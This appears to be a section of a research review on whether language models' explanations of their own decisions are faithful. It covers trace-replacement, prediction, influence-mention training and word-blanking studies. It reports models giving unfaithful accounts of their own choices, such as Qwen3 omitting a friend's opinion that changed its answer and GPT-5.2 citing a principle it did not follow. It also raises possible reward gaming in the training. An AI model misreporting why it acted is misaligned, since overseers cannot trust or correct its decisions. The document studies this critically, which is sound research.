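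When a model's reasoning trace strongly influences its action, a wrong trace can reduce performance. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found that replacing a model's trace with a wrong one cut its navigation score from 72.14% to 11.84%. They then trained models to choose the action first and explain it afterwards. In both driving and robot manipulation, these models outperformed models that reasoned first and models that gave no reasons. Choosing the action first protects it from a mistaken trace, but it also means that the explanation cannot have caused the action and that nobody can correct the car's next move by editing its reason.

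## Language models explaining their own choices

Many agents are now language models that output both their decisions and their reasons as text, whereas a driving model outputs a path as well as text. An agent that handles refund requests might output "reject" and then a paragraph explaining why, both produced by the same network.

When a language model explains why it rejected a refund, it generates the explanation as it would any other text. It has learned from human writing how people justify such rejections, and it can produce a fluent justification whether or not the stated reasons affected its decision. The explanation is therefore not a reliable first-hand report, even though the model is describing its own decision, whereas GPT-4 explained other agents' decisions from their decision paths.

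Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model has no access to the process behind its own predictions, but that may be too strong. In the usual design, the network computes later words partly from intermediate results it stored while processing earlier ones, so an explanation could carry some information about what caused the decision. However, ordinary training doesn't specifically reward the network for reporting those causes correctly. Researchers have started to measure how often models report causes correctly, mostly with single questions instead of agents that act over many steps.

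### Predicting the answer to a changed question

If an explanation shows how a model decides, it should help a reader predict how the model will answer a changed question. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* using yes/no questions that require general knowledge. They collected answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, then changed each question in seven ways, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a condition.

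In the human part of the study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the changed questions twice, first after seeing only its answer to the original question, then after seeing its explanation too. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. As in Zhang and colleagues' prediction study, some of the gain in accuracy may come from having a second try.

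One question was whether a bowling alley could use Dustin Hoffman's Oscars as pins. The model answered no, and its explanation mentioned the size and weight of pins, the different purpose of an award, and the damage to the Oscars. In the changed question, someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. The explanation doesn't show which reason was decisive, so a reader can't tell whether the model will change its answer. On questions of this kind, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

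Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions, and here the gains looked far larger, at about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But these judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
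| Questions on which it guessed | 74.5% | 91.0% |
| Guesses that were right | 83.5% | 88.6% |
| Right answers out of all questions | 62.2% | 80.7% |

Even if its guesses had become no more accurate, guessing more often would have raised the last figure to 76.0%. That accounts for about three quarters of the gain.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In most tasks, a model read a short profile and made a yes/no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease. The changed case was another profile from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer to the changed case, with and without seeing its explanation.

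Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Because there is less room for improvement when accuracy is already high, Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the result is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%.

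A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage could also have a simpler cause: a model that tends to give age a lot of weight may also tend to write about age, without drawing on whatever decided the particular case. Its explanations would then help readers predict its typical answers but could be wrong about an unusual one.

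In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, though anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

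### Adding an influence and checking whether the model reports it

The swapped dilemma shows that GPT-5.2's principle did not determine its choice. Researchers can look more systematically for influences that an explanation omits by adding one to the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) tests two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in this way and then trains them to report such influences.

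One prompt describes an old man standing on the sidewalk in front of a building and asks whether we can infer that he is taking a nap at a house. Both models answered no. When the researchers added a sentence saying that a friend thinks the answer is C, "maybe", Qwen3 switched to "maybe" and explained that the description contains no information about a nap or a house. That explanation sounds reasonable, but it doesn't mention the friend's opinion, which was the only change to the prompt.

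The test records two facts. Influence, I, is 1 if the added text changed the answer and 0 if it didn't. Mention, M, is 1 if the explanation refers to the added text and 0 if it doesn't. The model earns a reward of 1 when I and M are equal:

| Model | Answer with friend's opinion | I | M | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training | Maybe | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 after training on opinions | Maybe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
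| Llama before training | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Llama earns the reward for not mentioning the friend's opinion, because that opinion did not change its answer. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the added texts influenced the answer, which kept a model from doing well by always mentioning them.

During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt and answer, and training favoured those that earned the reward. The team scored the models by the correlation between I and M, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. A model that mentioned 80 of 100 real influences and 15 of 100 texts without influence would score about 0.65. Besides opinions, the team also tested single inserted words, such as "robustly":

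| Added text | Test questions | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Same datasets as in training | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | New datasets | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Inserted word | Same datasets as in training | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Inserted word | New datasets | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Training clearly changed what the models reported, but the ability to report inserted words hardly carried over to new datasets. Learning to report one kind of influence also did little to help models report the other. The paper's text gives Llama a score of 0.178 on opinions after training on inserted words, but its table lists 0.057 for that case and 0.178 for the reverse.

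The high scores for opinions may not require much self-knowledge. A model could earn much of the reward with the simple rule of mentioning the friend whenever its answer matches the friend's. This rule does not help with inserted words, on which both models scored lower. The trained models may have learned something better, because in one printed example they did not mention a family's opinion that matched their answer but had not changed it. Scoring the simple rule on the same data would show how much better the trained models do.

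Another weakness is that the test detects a mention by looking for the added word or a close variant. In the example above, the trained Qwen3 earned its reward by adding that the friend's answer of "C" is correct. That sentence endorses the friend's opinion without stating that the opinion changed the answer. In another case, the added word was "educated", and an explanation about people's "education level" got no credit.

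The team also labelled the influences only once, before training, so a model may stop following the friend during training but still earn a reward for mentioning them. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the improvement.

In a separate experiment, they trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether the added text had changed their answer. For inserted words, Qwen3's answers had a correlation of 0.55 with the truth. Even after learning to detect influences this way, models still failed to mention them in their explanations.

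*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026), a doctoral project presented at the autonomous agents conference AAMAS 2026, compares how strongly each part of the input affects the decision with how strongly it affects the explanation. This avoids searching for particular words. For the old man on the sidewalk, the friend's opinion might rank first for the decision and last for the explanation. Admoni reports that training on preferences between explanations brings the two closer together without making the model worse at its task. However, a part of the input can affect an explanation's wording without being given as a reason.

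### Fixed formats and free text

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations written by people, by the model itself and by another language model. The model's own explanations were the most template-like because they came as a fixed number of steps, while the others were free text.

The study tested whether explanations improve a model's answers when the prompt contains them as examples. Each prompt included six solved questions of a kind the model had previously got wrong. The table shows average accuracy for four models, with the examples chosen at random:

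| Task | No explanations | Model's own steps | Written by people | Written by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 79.1% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Relation between two sentences | 72.4% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 70.1% |
| Sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | – | 80.1% |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | 87.7% | – | 90.0% |
| Causal judgement | 61.9% | 65.0% | – | 65.0% |
| Maths problems | 72.4% | 69.0% | – | 76.8% |

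The model's own steps helped on two tasks and hurt on four. These results are weak evidence about the effect of the format, because the explanations also had a different author. Dhaini and colleagues scored faithfulness only for the model's own explanations, so their results can't be used to compare the faithfulness of steps and free text. For the example questions, they also gave the model the correct answer and had it explain that answer, so it was not explaining its own choices.

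The researchers used two measures of faithfulness. The first averages three checks, one of which removes key words from the question and tests whether the model recognises that information is missing. The second rewrites the explanation to support another answer and checks whether the model switches to that answer when given the new text. The measures disagreed on about half of the explanations. Some of that disagreement may be an artefact, because the researchers labelled only the top quarter on the first measure as faithful. If the second measure classed three quarters of the explanations as faithful, the two would have to disagree on at least half.

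The choice of measure mattered in practice. With either measure, using the explanations that scored as most faithful raised accuracy by only about one point on average. On maths problems, however, selecting explanations by the second measure raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 37 points and lowered the smaller Mistral 7B's by 41.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested stricter formats. For example, after a model classified "I hate waking up early" as negative, they had it name the one word that mattered most. If it named "hate", they blanked out that word and ran the model again in a new session. The explanation passed if the classification changed. On a set of short messages, only 14.0% of explanations from Tulu 2 13B, an open model, passed.

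The researchers then blanked out each word in turn, much as the Ms. Pac-Man explainer hides objects, to find the one with the largest effect. They trained the model to name that word, and the share that passed rose to 25.5%. In another format, the model had to edit one word so that its classification would change, and training raised its success rate from 30.3% to 59.5%.

Doi and colleagues also let the model name any number of words. Explanations then passed 23.4% of the time before training and 43.5% after. The looser format scored higher, but blanking out more words also makes the model more likely to change its answer, and a list of words is still far from free prose.

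Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had tested the same kinds of format. They saw no reason to trust free-form explanations that such checks can't cover. That is fair, but fixed-format explanations can also be unfaithful. One-word answers are easy to check, and Tulu 2's usually failed. The check can also fail a faithful answer, since a message may contain two negative words, either of which would be enough for a negative classification.

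### Do these tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models' explanations of themselves. Their first objection is that the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a changed answer may not be due to the experimenter's edit.

Researchers who use the tests can account for random variation by running each prompt many times. If a model answers "maybe" in 10 of 100 runs without the friend's opinion and in 60 of 100 runs with it, the opinion clearly affects the answer, though a single pair of runs could easily have missed the effect. Cheah and colleagues instead had the models always pick the most probable next word, which removes most of the variation but shows only one of the answers a model might give in ordinary use. Mayne and colleagues collected a single output for each question,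 so some of their predictors' errors may reflect chance.

Repetition does not fully answer the objection, because it measures an average effect and an explanation concerns one run. If the opinion never pushes the model away from "maybe", about 10 of the 60 runs would have ended in "maybe" anyway. An explanation that omits the friend would then be right in those 10 runs and wrong in the other 50, but the test provides no way to tell them apart. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also raises the question of whether a model has a single line of thought that an explanation could recover. The computation may instead be spread across the network, with an explanation showing only part of it.

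The second objection is that tiny changes to a prompt, such as removing a comma, can alter the answer. Testers can control for this. In the driving studies, Manalu and colleagues subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. A tester could likewise add a sentence in which the friend expresses no opinion.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that blanking out words produces unnatural text, and that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, it may still classify a message as negative after every negative word is blanked out. They accept, however, that this result can be evidence against an explanation that cites those words. Mayne and colleagues avoid unnatural text by using real profiles, but this works only where a dataset contains enough similar cases.

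Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to test whether explanations help people make better decisions, not only whether they are faithful. They suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to assess. A medical model could present the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, who can check the evidence against the patient's records without knowing how the model works.

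This suits a model that advises, but an agent that has already rejected a refund is harder to audit. Its explanation may correctly state that the returns period had ended, even though the agent rejected the refund because the message sounded angry. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", so their proposal still needs a test of faithfulness. An auditor could test the refund agent by rerunning the request many times with the same facts and a politer message.
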